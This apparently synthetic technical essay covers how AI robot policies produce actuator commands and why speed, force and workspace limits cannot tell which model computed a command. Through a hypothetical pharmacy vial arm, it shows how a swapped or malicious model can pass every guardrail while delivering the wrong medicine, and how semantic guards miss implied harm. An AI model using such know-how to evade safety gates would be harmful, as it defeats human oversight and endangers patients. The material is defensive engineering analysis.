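# Verifying the Provenance of AI-Generated Commands Before They Reach Physical Actuators

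## How a model's output becomes motion

A command's provenance is which model computed it, from which inputs, on which machine, and when. Learned models now generate many of the movement commands for robots, drones and industrial machines, but the safety equipment that screens commands before they reach the motors usually doesn't use this information. It compares each command with fixed limits, such as a maximum speed, and passes or stops it.

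*SoK*, a survey of robot security by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes early industrial robots that repeated programmed trajectories, then robots that planned their own paths from explicit mathematical models, and now robots built around large neural networks trained on text, images and other data. An engineer could trace an older robot's movement to a line of code or an equation. A newer robot's movements are computed from a file of several billion numbers, and anyone who replaces that file changes what the robot does without touching any other part of it.

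In a hypothetical hospital pharmacy, a robot arm places medicine vials into ten patient trays. Its model runs on a server in the next room and sends actions in batches of 50, each of which the arm executes in one second. A speed cap limits the arm to 0.25 m/s, or at most 5 mm per action and 25 cm per batch. All ten trays lie inside the arm's permitted workspace.

### From the camera image to the action chunk

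The model on the server is a policy, a learned model that maps a robot's observations and instructions to actions. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) writes this as a_t ~ π_θ(· | o_≤t, g). The action at time t is drawn from a probability distribution that depends on everything the robot has observed so far (o), the goal (g), and the model's parameters (θ).

The vial arm uses a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision-language model encodes the images and instruction, and a second network, the action expert, turns the encoding into a sequence of actions.

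A well-documented example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence presented in 2024. The model receives two or three camera images, the instruction and the current joint angles (Black, Brown et al., 2024). The action expert starts from 50 actions of random noise and corrects them all together in ten small steps. Each step has the form A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o), where A is the 50 actions and v is the correction the network computes from them and the observation o. After the tenth step, the noise has become a usable trajectory. Because the starting noise is random, the same observation can produce slightly different trajectories.

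The 50 actions form an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that a policy outputs at once. A robot need not execute the whole chunk. Wen and colleagues call the number of actions in a chunk K, and the number the robot executes before switching to a newer chunk H, the execution horizon. For π0, K is 50. Robots that run at 50 actions per second get a new chunk every 0.5 seconds, after 25 actions, and the slower arms, which run at 20 per second, get one every 0.8 seconds, after 16. *EndoVLA-OOV* (2026) describes a robotic endoscope that uses chunks of 20 actions at 20 motor commands per second. Each chunk covers one second, as on the faster π0 robots, but each new prediction replaces whatever remains of the old one.

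While the policy computes the next chunk of actions, the robot can either wait or keep moving. *vla.cpp* (2026) reports a test in which an industrial arm executed 25 actions at 20 per second, then stood still until the next chunk arrived. As the round trip increased from 111 to 3,653 milliseconds (ms) across four computing set-ups, the arm's effective rate fell from 17.7 to 5.0 actions per second. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) develops the alternative, in which the policy starts computing the next chunk early enough that an action is always ready.

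Either way, the arm acts on old images. Wen and colleagues give the average age of an observation when the robot acts on it as (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where L is the computing delay in steps. If the vial arm executes whole chunks and waits 86 ms for each one, its actions are based on images that are 0.58 seconds old on average, and the last action in each chunk is based on an image more than a second old.

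The effect of delay depends on the task. Wen and colleagues simulated tasks with targets moving at 0.1 m/s and found that a 100 ms delay cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% in one task, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% in another. When nothing in the scene moves, delay mostly slows the work. A robot handling trays on a table therefore has time for extra checks on each chunk, but one working at a conveyor belt might not.

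### From scaled numbers to motor current

The numbers in a chunk still have to be converted into physical units such as millimetres or degrees. Developers rescale the actions in their training data to a common range, the model learns to output values in that range, and separate software converts them back. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this using the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data. *FAN* (2026) notes that the widely used OpenVLA model and the π series also use percentiles.

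A common version of the conversion turns a model output z between −1 and 1 into low + (z + 1)/2 × (high − low), where low and high are the two percentiles. Suppose the percentiles for sideways steps in the vial arm's training data are −4 and +4 mm. An output of 0.5 then means 2 mm per action, or 0.1 m/s. With percentiles of −8 and +8 mm copied from another data set, the same output means 4 mm per action, or 0.2 m/s. The arm moves twice as far as it should but stays under its speed cap, which is why *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) counts these statistics as part of the policy.

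The controller software then turns a command such as "move the gripper 2 mm to the left" into motions of the individual joints. It runs much faster than the policy. The controller of the Franka arm, a common research robot, takes new values 1,000 times per second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, and Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* gives 500 per second for the control loop of its current arms. *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026) estimates that most VLA models run only 3 to 10 times per second. Chunks make up part of the difference, and interpolation makes up the rest. If the vial arm's controller runs at 1,000 cycles per second, it goes through 20 cycles for every action of the policy, and ordinary software has to fill in the targets between actions.

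The controller must also interpret the numbers it receives as the right kind of quantity. Franka's interface accepts joint torques, joint positions, joint velocities, gripper poses or gripper velocities, and the same list of numbers would produce quite different motions in each case. A motor drive in each joint then regulates the current through the motor's windings, typically thousands of times per second. The current sets the torque that turns the joint, and sensors in the joint send its new position back to the controller.

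Some robots divide the work less neatly. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a slow network that interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one that outputs joint targets 200 times per second, and a third that turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times per second. The third network has 10 million parameters, and Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. On such a machine, a command can be attributed to more than one model.

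### Where the model runs

A policy can run on a computer inside the robot, on a server nearby, or in a data centre. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot itself, and Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents it as a choice for robots that must work without an internet connection or network delay. The vial arm uses a nearby server, as does the robot in *Acting While Understanding* (2026), where the server computes the actions, the control loop stays on the robot's side, and communication takes about 10 to 15 ms. Black and colleagues measured a similar communication time for π0, which took 73 ms to compute a chunk and 86 ms when the images and actions also had to cross a Wi-Fi link.

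Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, compared the arrangements with a mathematical model of the hardware and the network. For a policy of π0's size it gives these times from camera image to received chunk:

| Where the policy runs | Connection | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | none | 52.6 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | wired, 1 gigabit | 3.8 ms |
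| Nearby server (B100) | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms |
| Nearby server (B100) | 5G | 27.8 ms |
| Data centre (B100) | wired, fast route | 23.4 ms |
| Data centre (B100) | 4G, slow route | 273.4 ms |

These are best cases. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, a carefully tuned program on a real graphics card reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed. Ordinary installations do much worse. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that four policies took 117 to 396 ms on an RTX 4090, a strong consumer card, and 304 to 2,603 ms on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to ride on a robot. The paper compares these times with the roughly 33 ms between commands in delicate contact work.

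Jung and colleagues conclude that such deadlines favour a computer on the robot or close to it, because a distant one adds network delay. Jiang and colleagues find that even a data centre beats the on-board computer if the network route is fast. Both findings are compatible with using a server in the next room. Larger policies also favour a server over an on-board computer. The 552-billion-parameter model of Yu and colleagues needs four H200 processors, which are data-centre hardware that a pharmacy arm would not carry. It took a median of 384 ms per chunk on a real robot.

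Where the model runs also determines who can replace it. If it runs on the robot, anyone with access to the robot's computer can do so. For the vial arm, it is anyone with administrator rights on the server, and for a policy in a data centre, it may be the staff of another company. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "trust boundary" for any point where information crosses into a part of the system with more power to act. The cable between the pharmacy's server and its arm is such a boundary, because the numbers in a chunk sent across it make the arm move medicine.

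### Hash, signature, message authentication code and nonce

Four standard tools of cryptography can protect what crosses that cable.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the vial arm's model file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash under a modern standard such as SHA-256. The hospital can therefore record the hash of the approved file and later compare it with the hash of the file on the server.

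A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a private key. The pharmacist uses a private key that only she holds to sign the list that assigns vials to trays. The arm checks the signature with the matching public key, which need not be secret. If someone else alters the list after she signs it, the check fails.

A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that both sides share. The server computes a short tag from each chunk and the key, and the arm repeats the computation and compares the tags. This is much faster than a signature, but the arm and the server can both produce a valid tag, so the tag cannot prove to an outsider which of them made it.

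A nonce is a value used only once. The arm sends a new random number as a nonce with each set of camera images, and the server includes that number in the data it tags. If someone records a chunk and replays it later, the arm rejects it because it carries the wrong number.

An arm that uses these tools can verify that a chunk is intact, recent, and from a machine that holds the right key, but not which model produced it, because the server's software tags any model's output in the same way. Asking the server for the hash of its model file doesn't help if an intruder controls the server, since the intruder can send back the old, correct value. Identifying the model requires attestation, which is signed evidence of what software a machine is running. This evidence often comes from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area of the processor.

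### Five questions about one command

Suppose the arm has just received a chunk that will make it carry a vial to tray 7. We can ask five separate questions about the chunk.

1. **Is the command within limits?** An action that moves the gripper 8 mm in a fiftieth of a second means 0.4 m/s, and the speed cap rules it out. A slow movement to any of the ten trays passes.
2. **Who sent it?** A laptop elsewhere on the hospital network could send a perfectly gentle chunk. Without the shared key it cannot produce a valid tag.
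3. **Does it fall within the task a person approved?** The pharmacist's list may put this vial in tray 3. Tray 7 is just as reachable, and the movement towards it just as slow.
4. **Which model computed it, and from what?** Someone may have replaced the model file on the server, which goes on tagging chunks as before. Or the approved model may have worked from the wrong camera image.
5. **Did the motion follow it?** The chunk may be right in every respect and the vial may still slip from the gripper, or a faulty joint sensor may bring the arm down over the neighbouring tray.

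A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. They are also easy to confuse, and the fourth is often left out. A review of research on runtime checks for physical AI by Or, who heads a company called STATE16, sorts the checks by function. They include whether the action fits the task, whether the robot's picture of the world is reliable, whether the motion is feasible, and whether the place and timing allow it. The scheme includes the model version only as a log entry for people who reconstruct the decision afterwards.

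## What speed, force and workspace limits check

A safety limit restricts a command or the resulting motion, for example by setting a maximum speed, force or joint angle, or by defining a permitted workspace. It can be written as a function g(a, s), where a is the proposed action and s is the state of the machine, including its joint angles, its speed and sensor data on nearby objects. The command passes if g(a, s) is zero or less and fails otherwise. The same convention works for a set of limits, all of which the command has to satisfy.

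The model that produced the action is not an input to the check. Suppose the pharmacy's approved model and a substituted model, meaning any model running in its place, both output a command to move the vial arm 4 mm left from the same position. Then a and s are identical in both cases, so g(a, s) and the verdict are too. Better sensors or tighter thresholds can't change this. For the verdict to depend on the model, the check would need a third input, p, for the command's provenance, making it g(a, s, p).

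The substituted model may send a different command a second later, and that command may fail the check. But the same command would also have failed if the approved model had sent it from the same position.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety filter as a function that takes a state and an action and returns an action. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) provides code for one that takes the observation, the proposed action, and a record of positions and speeds.

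### Joint, speed, force and workspace limits

A joint limit keeps each joint between a lowest and a highest angle. If the joint is at angle q and the command adds Δq, the limit is

g = max(q + Δq − q_max, q_min − q − Δq).

Suppose the vial arm's elbow is allowed to turn from −120° to 120° and is now at 118°. A command to add 3° would take it to 121°, so g = 1 and the command fails, while a command to add 1° gives g = −1 and passes. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the company's arms have separate limits for each joint, and an arm slows down or stops to avoid crossing them.

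A speed limit divides the distance of a movement by its duration and subtracts the maximum:

g = ‖Δx‖/Δt − v_max.

The vial arm's speed is capped at 0.25 m/s. A 4 mm step in a fiftieth of a second requires 0.20 m/s, so g = 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 and the step passes, while an 8 mm step in the same time requires 0.40 m/s and fails with g = 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

The maximum can also depend on the surroundings. Or gives the example of a warehouse robot that must be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. Its stopping distance is

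d = vτ + v²/(2b) + m,

where v is the speed, τ the reaction delay, b the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. At 1.2 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 s, braking at 1.6 m/s² and a margin of 0.2 m, the robot needs 0.95 m. If it has only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, the command fails, and the highest speed that would pass is about 1.04 m/s.

A force limit compares the contact force with a maximum, so g = F − F_max. The gripper maker Robotiq gives a maximum of 140 N for a hand or finger that the robot clamps against something. Suppose the vial arm's gripper is pressing on a technician's hand, and the force rises by 20 N for every millimetre it advances. After 6 mm the force is 120 N, and another 2 mm would raise it to 160 N, so g = 20 N and the arm has to stop. The same 2 mm step through empty air would pass because s is different.

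These limits apply to the arm but not necessarily to its tool. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the company's safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm) or monitor whether it works. A gripper could crush a vial while the arm stayed within all its limits.

A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a permitted region. If the right boundary is 600 mm from the centre of the table, then g = x + Δx − 600 for that side. At x = 598 mm, a 4 mm step to the right gives g = 2 and fails.

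All these checks depend on an accurate estimate of the robot's state. A cautious version tests the command against every state the robot might plausibly be in and uses the worst result. At an estimated x of 595 mm, the 4 mm step would normally pass. But if the estimate could be wrong by 3 mm, the gripper might end up at 602 mm, so the cautious check refuses the step.

### Replacing an action with the nearest permitted one

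Refusing a command stops the work, so many systems correct it instead. The filter looks for the permitted action u that is closest to the proposed action a:

minimise ½‖u − a‖² subject to g(u, s) ≤ 0.

Suppose the policy commands the vial arm to move 6 mm right and 8 mm forward in one action. That is a 10 mm step, but the speed cap allows only 5 mm per action. The nearest permitted action is 3 mm right and 4 mm forward, which is the same direction at half the speed.

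A correction can also change the direction of a movement. If the workspace boundary is 1 mm to the right and the policy outputs a movement of 4 mm right and 3 mm forward, the nearest permitted movement is 1 mm right and 3 mm forward. No model computed the command that reaches the motors, so a complete account of its provenance would have to include the filter's change.

When the limits are linear in the action, this calculation is a quadratic program, a standard problem that a computer can solve quickly. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes such a filter for an aircraft controlled by a neural network. It contrasts filtering with switching, where a pre-planned safety manoeuvre takes over until the danger has passed.

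A filter's corrections can make the policy perform worse. According to Huang and colleagues, a filter may push a robot into positions that were absent from the policy's training data, where its next actions are unreliable. They tested this on a real Franka arm with obstacles in its path. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations completed as few as 0% of runs safely and successfully, and training on more varied demonstrations raised that to as much as 90%. Policies therefore differ in how well they recover from the same filter's corrections.

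### Control barrier functions

A boundary check can come too late, because a moving arm needs time to stop. A control barrier function avoids this by limiting how fast the machine may approach the boundary. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops the method with cars in mind.

It starts with a function h(x) of the machine's physical state that is zero or positive when the machine is safe. Each action then has to satisfy

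ḣ(x, a) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small. At h = 0 it may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there. The condition is a safety limit like the others, with g = −ḣ − α(h), and the model is still not an input.

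Suppose a glass cabinet stands beside the vial arm. Let h be the distance to the cabinet in metres, and let α(h) = 2h. If the arm is 5 cm away and the policy commands 0.2 m/s towards the glass, the left side of the condition is −0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = −0.1, so the command fails. The highest permitted speed towards the glass is 0.1 m/s at 5 cm and 0.02 m/s at 1 cm. If the arm always moves at the highest permitted speed, the distance halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero.

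The function α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(h) = 10h, the arm could keep moving at 0.2 m/s until it was 2 cm from the glass. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents this adjustability as an advantage over filters that compute a safe region and typically intervene only at its edge.

Sometimes no action satisfies every condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the safety condition conflicts with what the motors can do. For example, a trolley that moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 cm to stop. If it is heading for a wall 10 cm away, no command from the filter can stop it in time. Engineers therefore have to show in advance that the machine will not get into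 such a state.

### What ISO 10218 asks for

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, workpieces and safeguards. The clause headings in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 edition of Part 1, correspond to the checks above as follows:

| Check | Heading in ISO 10218-1:2025 |
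|---|---|
| Joint angle and workspace | Limiting robot motion (mechanical, electro-mechanical, software-based or dynamic) |
| Speed | Speed limit(s) monitoring |
| Speed that depends on the distance to a person | Speed and separation monitoring |
| Contact force | Power and force limiting |
| Nearest-action filter | none |
| Control barrier function | none |

The headings for separation and force are listed under capabilities for collaborative applications, in which a person and a robot share a space. An engineer may add a nearest-action filter or a barrier function, but neither has its own clause.

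Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the ISO working group on the subject, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with a few in the 2011 edition (*Warning! Explicit Content*). KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, which describes the final drafts, says that an annex gives the triggering event and intended result for each function. Some functions are mandatory, some are optional, and others apply only to robots with a particular feature.

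One mandatory function in Part 2 is reduced speed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives its upper limit as 250 mm/s, the same as the vial arm's cap. By default, this function must meet performance level d, on a scale from a to e, or an equivalent grade in another standard. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* lists a dangerous-failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as one way to meet the new edition's minimum requirements. That is about one dangerous failure in 258 years of continuous operation. The rate measures how reliably a safety function works and does not cover where the commands come from.

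The standard doesn't cover every machine that runs a learned policy, because Part 1 excludes airborne, military, consumer, medical and healthcare robots, among others. But it counts pharmaceutical workplaces that are closed to the public as industrial environments, so the hospital's vial arm is a borderline case. Part 1 also has a clause on cybersecurity, but duties to identify software are separate from the motion limits.

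### Why engineers keep the limits independent

Engineers deliberately leave the source of a command out of these checks. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a safety layer that sits between the main controller and the machine, monitors the system, and intervenes when necessary. Engineers design this layer separately from the main controller, which can then be as complex as the task requires.

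This separation matters more when the controller is a learned model. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that developers update such models too often to recertify the whole system each time. Every command must pass through the actuator gate, which can block it, before reaching the motors. If the safety argument rests on this gate, developers can replace the model without redoing the argument.

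Wan and colleagues prove when this works. In their set-up, the gate determines a set of permitted actions before each decision, and a separately certified fallback takes over if the model proposes anything else. The probability of a safety violation over T decisions is then at most

α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Each α is an upper bound on the chance that the permitted set at that decision contains an unsafe action, and η is the remaining risk in the design, such as a flaw in the fallback. Suppose each α for the vial arm is one in a billion. At 50 actions per second, an eight-hour shift has 1.44 million decisions, so the α values add up to 0.00144, or about 0.14%, before adding η.

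This bound holds even if someone swaps in a malicious model mid-run. The theorem requires that the model can reach the motors only through the gate and that nothing the model supplies can affect the permitted set. A gate that relaxed its limits based on a model's own claim to be trustworthy would break the second condition.

Repeated proposals can weaken a gate that tests each action separately. Suppose the gate admits 5% of unsafe actions, and the model proposes another whenever the gate refuses one. If the errors are independent, the chance that the gate admits at least one of k unsafe proposals is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% after ten proposals and 92% after fifty. Wan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the whole permitted set to be safe at once. A fixed speed cap already works this way, because it rules out every step over 5 mm no matter how many the model proposes.

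Because the vial arm's speed cap does not depend on where a command came from, it still works if the model file is corrupt, a technician loads the wrong scaling statistics, or an intruder takes over the server, as long as the cap runs somewhere the intruder cannot reach. It needs no secret key or list of approved models. It also protects people when an approved model makes a mistake.

Upstream software may not enforce any limits. Gupta (2026) reports in *How VLAs Fail Differently* that OpenVLA's deployment script sends the model's outputs to the motors without checking their bounds, and that π0's software streams actions without validating them. A forum post, *Making actuator-boundary safety claims reproducible (SSC + conformance proposal)*, proposes a small hardware device between controller and motor that would enforce simple caps whatever the upstream software does. The proposal has not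 been adopted, and its author worries that unnecessary stops would tempt people to bypass the device. Bypassing it would violate the theorem's condition that the model has no other route to the motors.

A provenance check should therefore supplement these limits, which should stay in force for every model. The check is useful because Wan and colleagues' theorem covers only violations of the safety rules. A replaced model can still change how often the gate refuses commands and how well the robot does its task. Putting a vial in the wrong tray could harm a patient, but it counts as poor task performance unless someone has written the tray assignments into the rules.

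### A replaced network under an unchanged filter

Ma and colleagues replaced a policy behind a safety filter in a simulation, for reasons unrelated to security. They simulated a drone as a point moving in two dimensions, in some episodes with a circular obstacle. The filter used two barrier functions:

h_hard = ‖r‖² − R² and h_soft = ‖r‖ − R − D(v).

Here r is the drone's position relative to the obstacle, R is the combined radius of the obstacle and the drone, and D(v) is an extra margin that depends on speed. If R is 1 m and the drone is 3 m from the obstacle's centre, h_hard is 8, and it falls to zero on contact. The filter replaced any action that violated either barrier condition with the nearest permitted one.

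The first policy, a network with about 65,000 parameters trained to imitate 31,415 flights by a scripted pilot, failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. They replaced it with a different kind of network, with 3.17 million parameters, and left the filter unchanged. The new network imitated the recorded flights with about a tenth of the prediction error.

It then failed all 200 test episodes. The drone flew out of the arena each time without reaching its goal, but it never hit an obstacle. Ma and colleagues attribute the failures to small errors that built up until the drone was in places the scripted pilot had never visited. The two barriers concerned only the obstacle, so leaving the arena violated neither.

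Only half of the 200 episodes had an obstacle, so the absence of collisions is weaker evidence than it might seem. With no collisions in 100 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that such an erratic policy tested the filter harder than a competent one would have, because it flew close to obstacles. However, at the end of one episode they examined, the drone was about 141 m from the nearest obstacle. The main reason to expect no collisions is the mathematics of the barrier, and the simulation is consistent with it.

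The run illustrates how little a filter depends on the policy behind it. When the researchers changed the network's type, size and parameters, the filter needed no adjustment, but for the same reason it could not detect the change. The researchers did not try to hide the replacement, but a hidden one would have given the filter the same inputs.

### Whether speed violations predict failure

The limits might still serve as an indirect alarm if bad policies break them more often than good ones. Gupta tested a related idea in simulation, with three policies and 450 episodes. He counted how often each policy exceeded a speed limit and checked whether the count predicted task failure.

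Gupta uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has more violations than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Suppose two failed episodes had 5 and 1 violations, and three successful ones had 4, 2 and 0. The failed episode has more violations in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

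Gupta calculated these scores on subsets of 50 or 100 episodes:

| Policy | Simulated task | Success rate | AUROC, speed violations | AUROC, direction reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Pushing an object to a target | 56.5% | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| ACT | Passing a cube between two arms | 62% | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Diffusion Policy | Pushing an object to a target | 58% | 0.41 | 0.79 |

For ACT, the number of speed violations predicted whether an episode would succeed about as well as chance. For Diffusion Policy, successful episodes tended to have slightly more violations, which Gupta attributes to their larger and more confident movements. How often the commands reversed direction was a better predictor, since reversals were a sign that the robot was moving back and forth instead of making progress.

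Speed limits are meant to prevent injury, so the poor scores are not an argument against them. Success rates fell by 1 to 6 percentage points when the limits were enforced. None of the drops was statistically significant, but ACT had only 50 episodes in each condition, too few to rule out a real loss.

Gupta measured task failure, not provenance. The study identified the policy in every episode and included no secret substitutions. A substituted model might complete its task with no more reversals than the approved model, and no one has shown that reversals would expose it. The results show that a policy can fail often without its speed violations giving any warning. Run without limits, ACT failed in 19 of 50 episodes, mostly through actions that were physically plausible but wrong for the task.

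Gupta adds that some newer policies may produce valid movements towards the wrong target, which a monitor that checks only the actions could not detect. Whether an action is correct also depends on what the robot observed and what it was told to do.

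## How a substituted model can pass every conventional guardrail

A guardrail is any check that can stop or change a robot's command, from a speed cap to a program that judges whether an instruction is harmful. A substituted model can pass all of a robot's guardrails and still do the wrong thing. The argument for this has four premises:

1. In each state, a guardrail accepts a set of actions.
2. A useful robot needs that set to be large.
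3. Whether an accepted action is right depends on facts the guardrail does not hold, such as which vial belongs in which tray.
4. A different model can choose other actions from the same set.

For a safety limit g, the set of accepted actions in state s is A(s) = {a : g(a, s) ≤ 0}. If a robot has several guardrails, an action must belong to all their sets, so adding a guardrail can shrink the set of allowed actions but never enlarge it. Some designs deliberately keep this set as large as possible. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes filters that take over only at the boundary of the safe region. A substituted model can pass every guardrail and still act wrongly as long as the remaining set contains a wrong action in some state.

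It shows that a substitute can pass, not that most would. A model made for a different robot would probably fail at once. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, the substituted network flew the drone out of the arena every time, and an ordinary workspace limit would have stopped it. A substitute that behaves almost exactly like the approved model is harder to catch.

### Two trays exchanged

Suppose the pharmacist's list puts vial A in tray 3 and vial B in tray 7. The arm picks up each vial at the centre of the table. Tray 3 is 300 mm to the left and 400 mm forward, and tray 7 is 300 mm to the right and 400 mm forward, so each straight path is 500 mm long. At 4 mm per action, the arm covers either path in 125 actions, or 2.5 seconds. The approved model follows the list, but the substituted model puts vial A in tray 7 and vial B in tray 3.

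| Check on vial A | Approved model, tray 3 | Substituted model, tray 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 0.20 m/s, cap of 0.25 m/s | g = −0.05 | g = −0.05 |
| Contact force of 5 N, maximum of 140 N | g = −135 | g = −135 |
| 300 mm to the side of the centre, side boundary at 600 mm | g = −300 | g = −300 |
| Pharmacist's list | match | mismatch |

The two paths are mirror images, so checks against the speed, force and workspace limits give the same results for both, but one path delivers the wrong medicine to two patients. If ten vials each belong in a different tray, only one of the 10! = 3,628,800 ways to place one vial in each tray is correct, but all of them can stay within the limits.

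*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action safety from decision safety. Action safety covers physical constraints such as collisions and joint limits, while decision safety covers whether an action suits the task and its context. The paper notes that physical filters cannot reason about mistakes in the task. The exchange of trays is such a mistake. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) likewise deals with robot plans that pass the safety checks but fall outside the authorised mission.

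### Narrower limits

The hospital could catch the exchange by shrinking the accepted set, blocking nine of the trays and leaving open only the one that the list assigns to the vial in the gripper. But the guardrail would then need the pharmacist's list and a way to identify each vial, such as a barcode reader. Ordinary limits lack this information, and a guardrail that used it would be checking the task as well as the motion. It would also miss other kinds of mistakes, such as a model putting the right vial in the right tray upside down.

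Tightening the limits without adding such facts makes the robot less useful. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a layer of rules that replaced a robot's whole action with zero when the action broke a keep-out rule. Violations fell, but mostly because the robot barely moved. The rules also checked only one arm's position and missed a second arm that went out of bounds. Most of these tasks used randomly initialised modules, so they are weak evidence about competent policies. With competent policies, Huang and colleagues found that a filter's corrections lead the robot into situations its policy cannot handle.

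The strictest possible guardrail would accept only the right action in every state. To do that, it would have to work out the right action itself, which would make it a second policy. The hospital would still need to know which model was running inside the guardrail.

### Guardrails that judge meaning

Other guardrails use language or vision models to judge an action's purpose. *HazardArena* (2026) shows why this might be necessary. It pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same task that share the same layout and movements and differ only in meaning.

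The simplest guardrail checks the text of the instruction. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) took five simulated kitchen tasks and added harmful reasons to the instructions, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Three text guards flagged 92% to 98% of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly, but only 0% to 6% of those that implied it. Human annotators recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases. The robot policy, π0.5, completed the task in about 95% of runs in both cases.

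A text guard would be even less useful against a substituted model, because the instruction doesn't change. The guard would have nothing to flag in "Put vial A in tray 3", which is harmless and correct, even if the model made the arm carry the vial to tray 7.

Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, added a step that asks the robot's own model, before the first movement, whether it would carry out the instruction. Without this step, the model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials of plainly hazardous tasks, such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The check would have stopped all 15 of these trials and none of 15 harmless ones. However, the check relies on answers from a model that someone may have replaced, and even an honest answer about the vial instruction would be yes.

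A better approach is to compare the movement with the instruction. Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, do this with two cosines:

c_t = cos(v, p_t − p_e) and c_w = cos(v, p_w − p_e).

Here v is the direction of the commanded movement, p_e is the position of the gripper, p_t is the intended target, and p_w is a competing target. A cosine of 1 means the movement points straight at the target. If c_w exceeds c_t by more than a set margin, the check flags the action.

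When the substituted model starts moving vial A towards tray 7, c_w is 1. The angle between the two paths gives c_t = (−300 × 300 + 400 × 400)/500² = 0.28. The difference is 0.72, so the check would catch the exchange with any margin below that, provided it gets the correct target from a source the intruder does not control.

This check is the best case for a guardrail that judges meaning, but it is a poor test of which model is running. Jin and colleagues applied it to an unmodified OpenVLA policy on 600 simulated examples and found that 45.5% of its actions pointed at the wrong object or were ambiguous. If the approved model sets off the alarm almost half the time, an alarm is little evidence of a substitution. A more accurate policy would cause fewer false alarms. But the check covers only the direction of movement, not rotation, gripper state or contact forces, so a substituted model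 could carry the vial to the right tray and drop it from too high without setting off the alarm.

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to evaluate a whole recorded movement instead of a single action. The training recordings all showed successful tasks, but half were paired with an instruction for a different task of the same kind. The model detected mismatches with 90% accuracy in simulation and 74% on real-world data. If it wrongly rejected 26% of correct placements, ten correctly placed vials would produce 2.6 false alarms on average. Its result also comes after the movement, which is too late to prevent a collision, but a pharmacist could still move a misplaced vial before the tray leaves the room.

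Such checks tend to be slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, puts those that rely on heavy reasoning at about one per second, while the fast filters remain geometric. The vial arm receives one chunk per second, so it could just about wait for each to be checked, but a robot that receives a new chunk every half second could not.

### A second model that predicts consequences

A guardrail could also predict what an action will do. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this in simulation, using an exact copy of the simulator as an ideal predictor. The filter first ran each proposed chunk of actions in the copy. If the chunk would push another object aside, press too hard or tilt a carried object too far, the filter tested 15 alternatives from the same policy, and the robot executed the one with the fewest predicted violations. If all of them were unsafe, the filter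 could also choose a simple lifting motion.

This raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points across several policies on two sets of tabletop tasks. In one case, it lowered a policy's success rate from 88% to 83%.

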